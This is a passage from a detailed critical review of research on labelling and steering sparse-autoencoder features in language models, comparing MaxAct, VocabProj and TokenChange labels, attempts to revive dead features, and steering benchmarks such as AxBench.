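TokenChange is more consistent. It scores higher than MaxAct in six of the seven rows, and the confidence intervals don't overlap in three of those six. In the seventh, GPT-2's residual features, it scores only 0.7 points lower. All three methods labelled the same features, so comparing them feature by feature would have given a more precise result than comparing the averages.

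TokenChange's advantage is to be expected, since it runs the later layers. *From Input to Output* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its agent for describing both the input and output sides of a feature. The agent uses vocabulary projections only as a starting guess about the output, and treats the changes measured after amplifying the feature as evidence.

Each method also has an advantage on the test that resembles its own data. MaxAct describes a feature's activations, which the input test measures. TokenChange clamps a feature and lists the words that become more likely, and the output test also clamps a feature and looks for such words in the text. The judge is told to look for the literal words of the label, which favours labels based on lists of output tokens. The blog version, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, calls it unsurprising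 that each method does best in its own category.

That makes the contrary results more informative. MaxAct labels for Llama's residual features passed the output test 71.8% of the time, so activating texts can be a good guide to a feature's effect. The same labels passed the input test only 30.3% of the time, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. These features may strongly promote broad, easily recognised themes but activate only in contexts that are hard to guess from a short label.

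Transluce's selected labels, each the candidate that best predicted its neuron's activations, had the highest input score of any method. Their output score was 39.0%, well below VocabProj's 45.8% and only slightly above MaxAct's 36.9%, a difference that could be chance. As in Puri and colleagues' experiments, better input-centric labelling did little to improve descriptions of the neuron's effect.

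Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest that output-centric labels can often replace MaxAct while lowering the input score only slightly. Their example, a label written from the VocabProj and TokenChange tokens together, came within 3.5 points of MaxAct for Gemma's residual features. In the other six rows, the gap ranges from 9 to 34 points. Output-centric labels may be good enough for someone who only wants to steer a model, but in most of these models they are a poor substitute for MaxAct in describing what activates a feature.

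### Residual features, feed-forward features and layers

Feed-forward features did much worse on the output test than residual features from the same model. MaxAct's 35.1% for Gemma's feed-forward features is close to chance. The proposed explanation is that each feed-forward layer changes the residual stream only gradually, which could make its features harder to steer.

This can't be the whole explanation, because each clamp is calibrated to change the next-token probabilities by the same amount, so features with weaker effects get stronger clamps. The feed-forward features must therefore have changed the text in ways that were harder to recognise, perhaps by favouring many unrelated tokens. The strong clamps that some of them needed could also have pushed the model into unusual states.

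On the input test, VocabProj's pass rate was much higher for residual than for feed-forward features in Gemma 2 (50.1% versus 20.9%) and GPT-2 (23.7% versus 6.3%), but not in Llama-3.1 8B (18.2% versus 20.2%). Llama is the only one of these three models without tied embeddings.

One possible reason is that, with tied embeddings, a residual feature's output tokens may only name the current token, as in the earlier "cat" example. The list then describes the input. A feed-forward layer's output contains only what that layer adds, so it should carry less information about the original token.

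*From Input to Output* reports the same problem in early layers, where the projected tokens often resemble the activating ones. VocabProj's output scores are also lowest there. The middle layers are the most informative for that paper's agent, because neither the activating texts nor the projection reliably describes a feature's effect there. The average over all layers in the table above hides these differences.

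### Checking the judge and the labels with people

Six graduate students rated labels for 100 Gemma-2 2B features on how well each label described what activates the feature and how the feature affects the output. The labels came from MaxAct, VocabProj, and a combination of the evidence from all three methods. The combined labels did best on both criteria. Of the other two, MaxAct did better on inputs and VocabProj did better on outputs.

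These ratings agree with the automated tests for Gemma, but they share some of the tests' weaknesses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that the students judged the input side using the same data MaxAct had used to produce its labels, which may have favored MaxAct. VocabProj did slightly worse on the output side than in the automated test. The researchers think this is because people find it hard to spot subtle changes across many short texts. The ratings covered only Gemma, so they don't help explain why VocabProj did worse than MaxAct on Llama's residual features.

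In a separate experiment to check the judge model, three graduate students took the output test on 100 features, half from Gemma-2 2B and half from Llama-3.1 8B, using VocabProj labels. The researchers then applied the alternative annotator test, a statistical procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model agree with the remaining annotators. The model wins the comparison if its agreement is no more than a set margin below the person's.

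With a margin of 0.15, the judge won against all three students (p = 0.03). Because of the margin, a win doesn't by itself mean the judge was better than the student. However, the researchers know which feature produced each set of texts, so this task has a correct answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the judge outperformed the students.

This is reasonable support for using the judge, but the experiment used only VocabProj labels, so it is unclear whether the judge handles other labels equally well. A MaxAct label may describe a situation instead of naming words, and a joined label contains several descriptions, so either could be harder or easier to match to a set of texts.

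*Many Are My Names* (2026) later tested a steering judge on individual texts instead of whole sets. A human annotator saw the judge's description of an effect, an unsteered text and a steered one, but not the judge's verdict on that text. Across 191 texts, the annotator agreed with 90% of the effects the judge reported (its precision). This tests whether the reported effects are present in the text, but not whether they are specific to the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' two random features provide some evidence of specificity, because a label that fits any steered text would not help the judge pick the right set.

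### What combining the methods adds

A pooled label comes from one prompt containing the raw evidence from several methods, and a joined label strings together their finished descriptions. The table below gives the output results for both, along with the best single method. In the column headings, MA is MaxAct, VP is VocabProj and TC is TokenChange.

| Output test | Best single | Pooled MA+VP | Pooled MA+TC | Pooled VP+TC | Pooled, all three | Joined, all three |
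|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual | 56.5 | 52.0 | 61.9 | 63.0 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-2 2B, feed-forward | 40.3 | 38.6 | 46.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, residual | 72.0 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 67.4 | 71.2 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, feed-forward | 53.1 | 45.8 | 48.9 | 50.7 | 51.6 | 55.5 |
| GPT-2 small, residual | 44.1 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 44.2 | 47.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-2 small, feed-forward | 38.3 | 38.1 | 40.3 | 40.9 | 37.1 | 37.2 |
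| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 45.8 | 40.7 | 41.7 | 44.3 | 41.8 | 44.6 |

For Gemma, joining all three descriptions beats the best single method by about 10 points for both types of feature. For the other models, the gain is at most 3.4 points, and joining scores slightly lower than VocabProj alone for GPT-2's feed-forward features and the Llama Instruct neurons.

Most of Gemma's gain on this test doesn't depend on activating texts. Pooling the two lists of output tokens gives 63.0% for residual features, and adding the activating texts raises this to 64.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Pooling the lists may help because a token that appears in both is less likely to be noise.

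The corresponding results for the input test are

| Input test | Best single | Pooled MA+VP | Pooled MA+TC | Pooled VP+TC | Pooled, all three | Joined, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual | 56.6 | 66.9 | 67.0 | 53.1 | 66.6 | 57.7 |
| Gemma-2 2B, feed-forward | 50.4 | 56.6 | 56.4 | 24.3 | 55.7 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, residual | 30.3 | 36.9 | 37.2 | 20.9 | 36.0 | 28.5 |
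| Llama-3.1 8B, feed-forward | 56.4 | 62.1 | 65.8 | 22.6 | 62.7 | 39.1 |
| GPT-2 small, residual | 44.4 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 29.2 | 60.4 | 42.4 |
| GPT-2 small, feed-forward | 39.7 | 51.2 | 51.1 | 7.1 | 50.2 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 85.6 | 86.7 | 87.2 | 72.4 | 86.2 | 84.9 |

Leaving aside Transluce's selected labels, MaxAct is always the best single method here. Joined labels score 15 to 19 points lower than MaxAct for feed-forward autoencoder features and about the same in the other rows.

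Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that label length explains why pooling does better on the input test and joining does better on the output test. In the input test, a longer label gives the sentence writer more chances to include an activating word, while in the output test, a concise label is easier to match to a text. But joined labels should usually be longer than pooled ones, because joining strings three descriptions together and the pooling prompt asks for one or two sentences. If length were the reason, joining should do better on the input test.

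A more likely reason is that joining descriptions into one label affects the two tests differently. The sentence writer has only five activating sentences to spread over three descriptions. If each sentence based on the MaxAct description has a 20% chance of activating the feature and the others never activate it, the pass rate is 67% with five MaxAct sentences but only 36% with two. The judge can pick the right set if any one of the three descriptions matches it, so the extra descriptions do less harm.

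Pooling raises the input score for every type of autoencoder feature. Adding one list of output tokens to the activating texts improves on MaxAct by 6 to 15 points. The output tokens may help the explainer work out what the activating texts have in common, as "year" helps make sense of "Election" and "Inauguration". The resemblance between a test and a method's data can't explain the gain, because the added evidence comes from the output side.

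The gain from pooling could also come from a difference in prompts. The pooled labels came from a new prompt with a worked example, while the MaxAct labels came from Neuronpedia's older procedure. The check on 1,080 features used the older procedure too. For GPT-2's feed-forward features, VocabProj labels passed the input test only 6.3% of the time, yet adding the same tokens to the activating texts raised the score by 11.5 points. It would be surprising if such uninformative tokens helped so much. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to run the new prompt on activating texts alone, or replace the output tokens with those of a random feature. For the neurons, where MaxAct already scored 85.6%, pooling added at most 1.6 points.

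Even if the prompt accounts for part of the gain, the Gemma results show that one label can describe both a feature's inputs and its outputs without a trade-off. For Gemma's residual features, the label pooled from all three methods beat MaxAct by 10 points on the input test and by almost 16 on the output test. For Llama's residual features, the pooled label beat MaxAct by about 6 points on the input test but did no better on the output test, where MaxAct already did as well as TokenChange.

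## Comparing the two descriptions by hand and activating dead features

Average pass rates don't show how the two labels for a single feature relate to each other. To find out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues read the MaxAct and VocabProj labels of 100 features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public set of autoencoders for Gemma 2. Half were residual features and half were feed-forward features. They left out TokenChange because its labels were often similar to VocabProj's. The pairs fell into four classes, shown here with the published examples in shortened form:

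| Relation | Share | MaxAct label | VocabProj label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, particularly horror, drama and fantasy | Genres in storytelling or media, particularly horror and suspense |
| Composition | 23% | Political events and milestones | Measures of time, such as days, weeks and months |
| Abstraction | 23% | Bird species and wildlife activities | Birdwatching and ornithology |
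| Different | 13% | Notable locations, organisations or events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalisation |

The two storytelling labels are very similar, but the feature is in layer 3, and VocabProj is least reliable in early layers. TokenChange, which runs the 22 layers after layer 3, produced a label about music and entertainment genres. Two similar labels therefore don't guarantee that amplifying the feature will have the effect they describe.

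In a composition, the labels cover different aspects of the feature and describe it better together than either does alone. An example is the feature that seems to help the model produce phrases like "election year". Someone with only the MaxAct label might amplify it to get text about politics, but would probably get text about weeks and weekends. With only the VocabProj label, they might expect it to activate on calendars, and the explainer did interpret it as concerning "scheduling or planning events". A reader with both labels can predict more specifically that the feature should make "day" or "year" more likely to come next after a word like "election".

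Abstraction means that the output tokens express a broader concept than the activating texts. The bird labels don't illustrate this well, since "bird species and wildlife activities" is, if anything, broader than "birdwatching and ornithology". Another reader might have classed them as similar. If all the abstraction cases were reclassified that way, the similar class would grow from 41% to 64%. The paper doesn't report how often independent readers agreed on the classes.

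The last class is for labels with no clear relation. In the published example, the mismatch may come from the VocabProj label. TokenChange described the same feature in terms of the word "general", which has a plausible link to organisations and places through names like "General Assembly" and "Attorney General". If the feature helps the model write such names, it belongs in the composition class.

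### Which features the shares describe

The shares apply only to a selected group, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues considered only descriptions that passed both the input test and the output test. In their larger comparison, 20.9% of VocabProj labels for Gemma's feed-forward features passed the input test. If both labels had to pass, about four-fifths of those features could not have entered the sample. For residual features, 49.2% of MaxAct labels passed the output test, so about half would be excluded. These pass rates are only a rough guide, because they also include larger autoencoders than the ones in the manual reading.

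Without this selection, many pairs would look different only because one of the labels was wrong. But the selection probably also raised the share of similar pairs, because a VocabProj label is most likely to pass the input test when the feature's inputs and outputs are alike. The share of all Gemma features whose activating texts and output tokens have the same theme is therefore probably lower than 41%.

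Some of the selected labels may also have passed by luck. With 100 features, the 41% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The reading shows that all four relations occur and that the second label often adds something, but the exact shares are rough estimates.

### Features with no recorded activation

If no text in the sample activates a feature, there is no MaxAct label to compare. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that up to 29% of the features in some Gemma 2 autoencoders were dead in this way. They relied on Neuronpedia's records, which cover a limited amount of text. Neuronpedia lists 36,864 passages of 128 tokens (about 4.7 million tokens) for a residual autoencoder in layer 19 and 24,576 passages (about 3.1 million tokens) for a feed-forward autoencoder in layer 22.

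A rare feature can easily be missing from a sample of this size. If it activates on a share $r$ of tokens, the chance that it never activates in $N$ tokens is about

$$(1-r)^N \approx e^{-rN}$$

By this calculation, a feature that activates once in 10 million tokens would have a 62% chance of looking dead in the residual sample. But it would have activated about 400 times during training, because Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used 4 billion tokens to train the *Gemma Scope* autoencoders with about 16,000 features.

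Other dead features result from failures in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives two common causes. A feature may start out pointing to a region that few inputs reach, or other features may already account for the common patterns, so the feature has nothing useful to add.

A third cause of dead features is the geometry of the model's internal vectors. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained identical autoencoders on two models. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. In some models, a few dimensions have large values on every input, so all the internal vectors point in roughly the same direction. A feature that points the opposite way can't activate on any of them. Such features are dead before training begins, although some start activating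 during training.

If poor training causes dead features, better training should produce fewer of them. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that about 20% of features were dead in standard autoencoders with 4,096 features, and that a modified training method reduced this to nearly zero, including on Gemma-2 2B. This makes it less likely that most dead features represent rare topics, though Gemma Scope's autoencoders are larger and use a different activation function.

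The two explanations can also overlap. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data, found that features counted as dead still activated occasionally, but too rarely for the test to detect. The paper attributes this to autoencoders settling into poor solutions. So even a feature that activates occasionally may be a by-product of poor training.

### Building prompts from a feature's output tokens

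Output-centric methods can describe dead features because they need only the decoder direction. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used this to look for inputs that would activate 1,850 features of Gemma-2 2B that were dead according to Neuronpedia. For each feature, they made 1,600 prompts:

- 150 sentences that Gemini wrote from the feature's descriptions.
- 1,450 sequences of tokens from the feature's VocabProj and TokenChange lists, each after the special token that marks the start of a text.

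The second group contained 250 sequences of two tokens, 250 of three, 200 of five, 200 of twelve, 100 of 25 and 50 of 32. That leaves about 400 single tokens. The explainer model is normally given only 140 tokens from the two methods, so the experiment must have used tokens from further down the lists. It included tokens from both the top and the bottom, in case a feature activated on tokens it suppresses.

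According to the paper's main text, the sentences came from VocabProj and TokenChange descriptions, but the appendix lists VocabProj and MaxAct. The main text is more plausible, since MaxAct needs examples that activate the feature and a dead feature has none.

A feature counted as revived if any of its prompts activated it. The results were much better for residual features:

| Type | Revived | Reported share | Implied sample |
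|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 491 | 62% | 792 |
| Feed-forward | 85 | 9.1% | 934 |
| Total | 576 | | 1,726 |

The implied total doesn't match the 1,850 features the researchers say they sampled. Rounding can't explain the gap, because the published percentages allow at most 1,737. The researchers also say they split the sample equally between the two types, which would mean about 925 of each and a residual share of 53% instead of 62%. Perhaps some autoencoders had too few dead features to fill their quota, but the researchers don't explain the difference. Either residual share is still much higher than the 9% for the other type.

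Most of the successes came from prompts made of a start token and one other token, which activated 423 features, or 73% of the 576. Gemini's sentences activated 70, which is 12% of the 576 and about 4% of all the dead features tested.

### What a two-token prompt shows

Activating a feature with a two-token prompt rules out the geometric failure in which no input can activate it. It doesn't show that the feature has a role in ordinary text, where the model nearly always has more than one token to work with.

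Such prompts are also unlike most of the text behind Neuronpedia's records. Each passage has only one token directly after the start, so at most 14% of Gemma's 256,000 tokens can appear in that position across 36,864 passages. Many tokens on VocabProj lists are rare, too. On Neuronpedia's page, the highest-scoring tokens of the layer 19 feature include "CreateTagHelper" and "ConstraintMaker", which are names from computer code. A dead feature might activate when "ConstraintMaker" is the first word of a text and on almost nothing else.

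The start token is another complication. Lieberum and colleagues left it out of the training data, so training didn't control how features respond to it. Later tokens can't affect Gemma's internal vector at the start token, so a feature that activates there would activate on every prompt that begins with this token. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't say whether they ignored activations at that position.

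The choice of tokens may also explain why residual features were easier to revive. Because Gemma has tied embeddings, a prompt with one of VocabProj's top tokens adds a vector along the decoder direction to the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues initialize each feature's encoder direction to equal its decoder direction, then let the two diverge. If the two directions are still similar, the token will tend to activate the feature.

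This could happen even if the feature had learned nothing. Any direction, even a random one, has some tokens that match it best, and feeding them to the model could activate a feature that reads along that direction. A feed-forward autoencoder doesn't receive the token's own vector directly, which fits the much lower success rate there. The rate was lower even though Neuronpedia used a smaller sample for feed-forward autoencoders, which should have left more rarely active features among those counted as dead. If the explanation is right, two-token prompts should work best in early layers, where the model has changed the token's vector least. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't break the results down by layer.

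### The missing control

To find out whether a feature's own output tokens helped, the experiment needed a comparison with other tokens. The simplest control would use the same number of prompts, with the same lengths, filled with random tokens from the vocabulary. The paper reports no such control. Without one, the 62% could partly reflect the number of attempts. Suppose a feature activates on one in every 400 tokens when the token directly follows the start. The chance that at least one of 400 random tokens activates it is

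$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{400}\right)^{400} \approx 63\%$$

Random tokens alone could then produce a revival rate like the one reported for residual features. Nobody has measured how often dead Gemma features respond to random tokens, so this shows only that the random-token control matters.

The nearest available baseline comes from ordinary features. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) prompted GPT-2 small with a start token followed by a single token, covering every token in its vocabulary. In a widely used autoencoder for layer 8, 76% of the features activated on at least one of these two-token prompts, so such activation is common. But they tested the whole vocabulary, on a different model, and did not focus on dead features, so 76% isn't the rate to expect from 400 random tokens in Gemma.

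Their results also suggest that failing to find an input that activates a feature is weak evidence that the feature is dead. A minority of the GPT-2 features didn't activate on any of 212,000 common short sequences, and these features seemed to have more interesting meanings than the rest. A feature that needs a paragraph of context would probably not activate on short strings of unrelated tokens either.

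A better control would test each dead feature on the prompts made for another dead feature. These prompts would still have unusual tokens and Gemini's writing style, so if a feature's own prompts succeeded more often, that would show that its output tokens carry information about its inputs. A second control could repeat the search on features with random directions, to test whether the trained directions matter.

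The 70 features that responded to sentences are probably harder to explain by chance. A feature with no activation in 4.7 million tokens very likely activates on fewer than one token in 1.5 million. If Gemini's sentences averaged 20 tokens, each feature was tested on about 3,000 tokens. The same amount of ordinary text should activate only about four of the roughly 1,726 features, even allowing for the smaller feed-forward sample. The descriptions may therefore have helped, although the sentences could also differ from Neuronpedia's text in ways unrelated to the descriptions.

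One revived feature, from layer 23, has top output tokens about games and players. VocabProj labelled it "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics". The prompt "**Player Agency**: Choices and consequences, branching narratives" activated it. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified the feature, the model wrote about game tutorials, game balance and *FIFA 22*.

Here the output tokens, the activating prompt and the steered text all agree. But the steered text would look the same even if the feature never activated on its own. Neuronpedia's sample almost certainly includes text about games, none of which activated the feature. "Gaming" is therefore a reasonable guide to what amplifying the feature does, but too broad as a description of what activates it.

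## Steering tests of which features have a describable effect

Amplifying the gaming feature had a clear effect, even though its label was too broad to identify what activates it. More often, a researcher has a label that accurately describes the activating texts but no evidence about the effect. Several groups have used steering to test how much can be inferred about the effect from such a label. Their answers differ, mostly because they define a good input label and a describable effect differently.

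### Scoring a description against steered text

The EleutherAI paper *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced intervention scoring, which checks whether steering a feature makes the model's text fit a description better. It has four steps:

1. Take 40 passages that activate the feature and cut each one off at the first token where it activates.
2. On ten of the passages, raise the feature's activation and list the tokens that gain the most. An explainer model writes a short description from these lists.
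3. On the other 30, let the model write up to eight more tokens, once with the feature raised and once without.
4. Have a scorer model read each text and estimate how probable the description is.

If $d$ is the description, the score is the average of

$$\log p(d \mid \text{steered text}) - \log p(d \mid \text{ordinary text})$$

For example, if the scorer gives "reputation" a probability of one in 1,000 after the ordinary text and one in 50 after the steered text, the difference in log probability is $\ln 20$, about 3. Because very strong steering can make almost any feature look easy to describe, the researchers compared features at the same KL divergence from the unsteered output. In layer 32 of Gemma-2 9B, trained features scored higher than both the features of a random autoencoder and the same trained features with shuffled descriptions.

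For one feature in that layer, the effect was much easier to describe than the activating text. The feature makes the model write words associated with reputation. It activates where such a word is likely to come next, and those passages have little else in common. When a language model used the feature's input-centric label to sort passages into activating and non-activating ones, it scored 0.6, where guessing would score about 0.5.

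If many features were like this one, input-based and intervention-based scores would be negatively correlated. In layer 32 they were, but only weakly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the correlation as covering several input-based scores, but the paper itself reports it for only one, fuzzing. In a fuzzing test, a language model reads passages with highlighted tokens and uses the label to judge whether those are the tokens that activate the feature.

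The two scores also rate different descriptions of the same feature. Fuzzing rates a label written from activating texts, while intervention scoring rates a label written from the effects of steering. The correlation therefore suggests that features that are easy to describe from their inputs are slightly harder to describe from their outputs. It doesn't show whether an input-centric label correctly describes the effect of steering. To test that, the researchers would have had to give the input-centric label to the scorer in step 4. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test is similar, and MaxAct labels passed it far more often for some models and types of feature than for others.

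The correlation also didn't hold in every layer. In early layers, nearly all features had low intervention scores, so the scores varied too little to correlate with much. There was little correlation in the last layer either, and the paper doesn't explain why.

### Effects outside the labelled topic

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) looked for effects that people would not expect from a feature's activating texts. The researchers steered each of 29 Claude 3 Sonnet features related to social bias and politics, and gave the model multiple-choice tests. The model kept most of its accuracy on general knowledge questions with steering factors between −5 and 5, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

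Many features had the effects their labels suggested. Raising a "pro-life" feature, for example, made the model choose anti-abortion answers much more often. But it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, although it did not appear to activate on text about immigration. A feature about immigration raised that share by only 3.9 points. Another feature, labelled "gender bias awareness", increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%.

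Some of this surprise comes from the labels. The full label of the immigration feature is about foreigners taking jobs from native workers, a much narrower topic than immigration. The label "Gender bias awareness" doesn't indicate whether the feature strengthens or weakens bias, and Anthropic notes that automated labels often leave out the direction.

The link between abortion and immigration also appears without steering. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) reports that the model chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when its prompt told it to generally support abortion rights, and 51.5% of the time when the prompt told it to generally oppose abortion. The model evidently associates opposing abortion with opposing immigration, so "conservative positions" might describe the effect of the pro-life feature better than "pro-life" does. Steering suggests this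 broader description, which the activating texts would not.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) found that measurements taken before steering partly predict how much it will disturb other features. These measurements, such as how a feature's activations are distributed and which logits it affects directly, require little compute. But the most useful measurement differed from model to model, so a rule learned on one model may not work on another.

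### The input score and the output score

Arad and colleagues approached the problem by giving each feature two scores, one for its inputs and one for its outputs. Both scores use the feature's top 20 tokens under vocabulary projection. Call this list $L$. For the input score, the researchers take 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and collect the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the share of them that also appear in $L$:

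$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steer the feature with a factor of 10. They then find the token in $L$ that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If $p$ is its probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, they compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

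A neutral prompt gives the projected tokens very little probability before steering, so one steered run is enough in practice. The rank hardly matters because Gemma has about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th loses only 0.4% of its score. $S_{\text{out}}$ is therefore close to the probability of the most likely token in $L$. A feature that spreads a probability of 80% evenly over 20 related tokens scores only about 0.04, compared with about 0.8 if one token gets all of it.

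Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were usually high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, output scores rose and input scores fell to almost zero. Features in the layers between scored low on both. The researchers interpret this as a progression from features that detect input to features that drive output.

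That interpretation fits the work on feed-forward neurons, but the scores exaggerate the contrast. In Gemma, an early feature's projected tokens often name the current token, which raises its input score. A late feature has few layers left to change its direction, so strong steering almost inevitably makes its projected tokens more likely. In the middle layers, the low scores may mean only that the projection describes both the inputs and the outputs poorly.

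### The "primary" and "hair" features

One feature in layer 8 has variants of "primary" at the top of its list. It also activates on that word, so its input score is 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. With weak steering after the words "She saw a", the model wrote about a woman in black clothes, with no sign of the feature. With very strong steering, it just repeated "school".

A feature in layer 22 has variants of "hair" at the top of its list, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the best steering strength, the model wrote about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess", but with stronger steering it wrote only "hair".

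The "primary" feature has an effect that is easy to describe, although Arad and colleagues present it as one that fails to steer the model meaningfully. It makes the model continue as if the previous word had been "primary". Even at medium strength, where they saw no effect, the model wrote about "a teacher who was responsible for teaching her son". That subject fits "primary school", though one sentence could be a coincidence. The feature's output score is almost zero because the projected tokens don't include "school", which TokenChange might well have found.

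### Why few features score high on both

Most features had a high value on at most one of the two scores. The input score doesn't measure whether a feature's input label is good, so this result doesn't show that a good input label is a bad sign for steering. Cunningham and colleagues' apostrophe feature has an accurate input label, "apostrophes", but its input score would be zero if its projected tokens were all variants of "s". The "hair" feature has an input score of zero, but it may activate on some easily described set of texts.

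The result does show that features seldom promote the tokens that activate them. This is unsurprising for a model that predicts the next token, because text rarely repeats a word immediately.

Even the exceptions, which have high input and output scores, tend to promote tokens that follow their top token. One has "contact" at the top of its list, but steering it produces "lenses", which is further down. Someone who chose this feature to make the model write about contacting people would therefore get text about eyesight. Another has "missions" at the top and produces "statement". Arad and colleagues checked this pattern with pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two tokens occur together than chance would predict. Features with high input scores tended to generate tokens that commonly occur with their top token, whether or not their output scores were high.

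*From Input to Output* compares descriptions instead of tokens, so it comes closer to testing whether a good input label goes with a describable effect. Its agent interpreted 250 features from five layers of Gemma-2 2B. For 215 of them (86%), both the input description and the output description passed their tests. The paper then sorted these pairs by how the two descriptions were related:

| Relation | Share | Input | Output |
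|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Different but connected | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "Progress" and related forms | British forms such as "whilst" |

A feature with a good input label usually has a describable effect too, but in about 70% of cases the effect doesn't match the concept named in the label. The 86% figure is probably an overestimate, because the agent could revise its descriptions for up to ten rounds using the same scores that decided whether they passed. The output test also uses changes in logits, so a description can pass even if the effect is too weak to matter in generated text.

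A feature's output description can be poor even if its effect is easy to describe. On 100 features, TokenChange descriptions scored 27.8% on the same output measure, and the agent's descriptions scored 66.7%. The agent had the advantage of revising its descriptions against that measure, and it intervened in texts that activate the feature, whereas TokenChange uses random passages.

### Filtering features before steering

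A simple way to use the output score for steering is to discard every feature that scores below some threshold. Arad and colleagues tested this by measuring generation success, the average number of tokens from $L$ in a steered text. They generated up to 20 tokens after each of 50 short openings, such as "The news mentioned". For each feature, they chose the steering strength that best balanced generation success and fluency, excluding strengths that produced more than three tokens from $L$ per text.

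Without a filter, generation success averaged about 0.5 to 0.6. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by around 0.4. Keeping random subsets of the same size did not significantly improve it.

Some of the gain comes from leaving out early layers. Features from later layers averaged about 0.8 before filtering, so roughly a third of the improvement requires no output score. But filtering by output score raised the average to 1.1–1.4 within the later layers too, so the score adds information beyond a feature's depth.

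The test is also partly circular, because the output score measures whether strong steering makes a projected token likely, and generation success counts the same projected tokens in the text. The result is still informative, since the score from one opening at one fixed strength predicted the results for 49 other openings, at strengths chosen separately for each feature. But a feature like "primary", whose effect is absent from its list of projected tokens, does badly on both measures however consistent that effect is.

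### The AxBench result

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, avoids this circularity because it doesn't count projected tokens. It asks the model to follow an instruction while an experimenter steers it towards a concept. A judge model then rates the text from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept ($C$), how closely it relates to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

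$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero. A text rated 2 for fluency and relevance but 1 for the concept scores 1.5.

For autoencoder features, the target concept is the feature's label on Neuronpedia, whose older labels come only from activating texts. The benchmark therefore directly tests whether steering a feature produces the concept in its input-centric label. By that standard the labels did badly, with published scores below 0.2 out of 2. Arad and colleagues suspected that poor feature selection was partly to blame, and repeated the test on 500 concepts in each of two layers of Gemma-2 9B, filtering by output score:

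| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, published AxBench score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, new run, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, published | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, published | 0.602 | 0.580 |
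| Prompting, published | 1.075 | 1.072 |

ReFT-r1 learns to detect and steer a concept from labelled examples, and LoRA is an inexpensive form of fine-tuning.

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement from filtering, but they compare their filtered scores with the published ones. Their own unfiltered run already scored much higher than the published results. Over that run, filtering improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and by only 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, the unfiltered run had already achieved about three-quarters of the gain over the published score.

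They suggest that the unfiltered scores rose because they sampled different instructions, or because a judge model's scores are unstable. They also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, while the original benchmark used an OpenAI model. Another possible reason is the order in which they combined the ratings. By their description, they averaged each rating over a concept's five test texts and then took the harmonic mean, whereas later papers that follow AxBench take the harmonic mean for each text first.

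Suppose one fluent text includes the concept but ignores the instruction, and another follows the instruction but omits the concept. Each gets an overall score of 0, so their average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower the score, so it may explain some of the difference.

These differences also complicate comparison with other methods, whose scores come from the original benchmark. Arad and colleagues state that filtered features reach 90.7% of the score of the best representation-based method at layer 20, but that figure is relative to LoRA. Relative to ReFT-r1, which scored higher, they reach 87%.

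### How many concepts remain after filtering

The filtered average also covers fewer concepts than the other methods do. ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting were all scored on every concept, while the filtered score counts only concepts whose feature passed. Arad and colleagues don't report how many passed, but their averages set an upper limit. No concept can score below zero, so the concepts that passed can't have a higher total than all 500 together. If $n$ concepts passed the 0.1 threshold at layer 20, then

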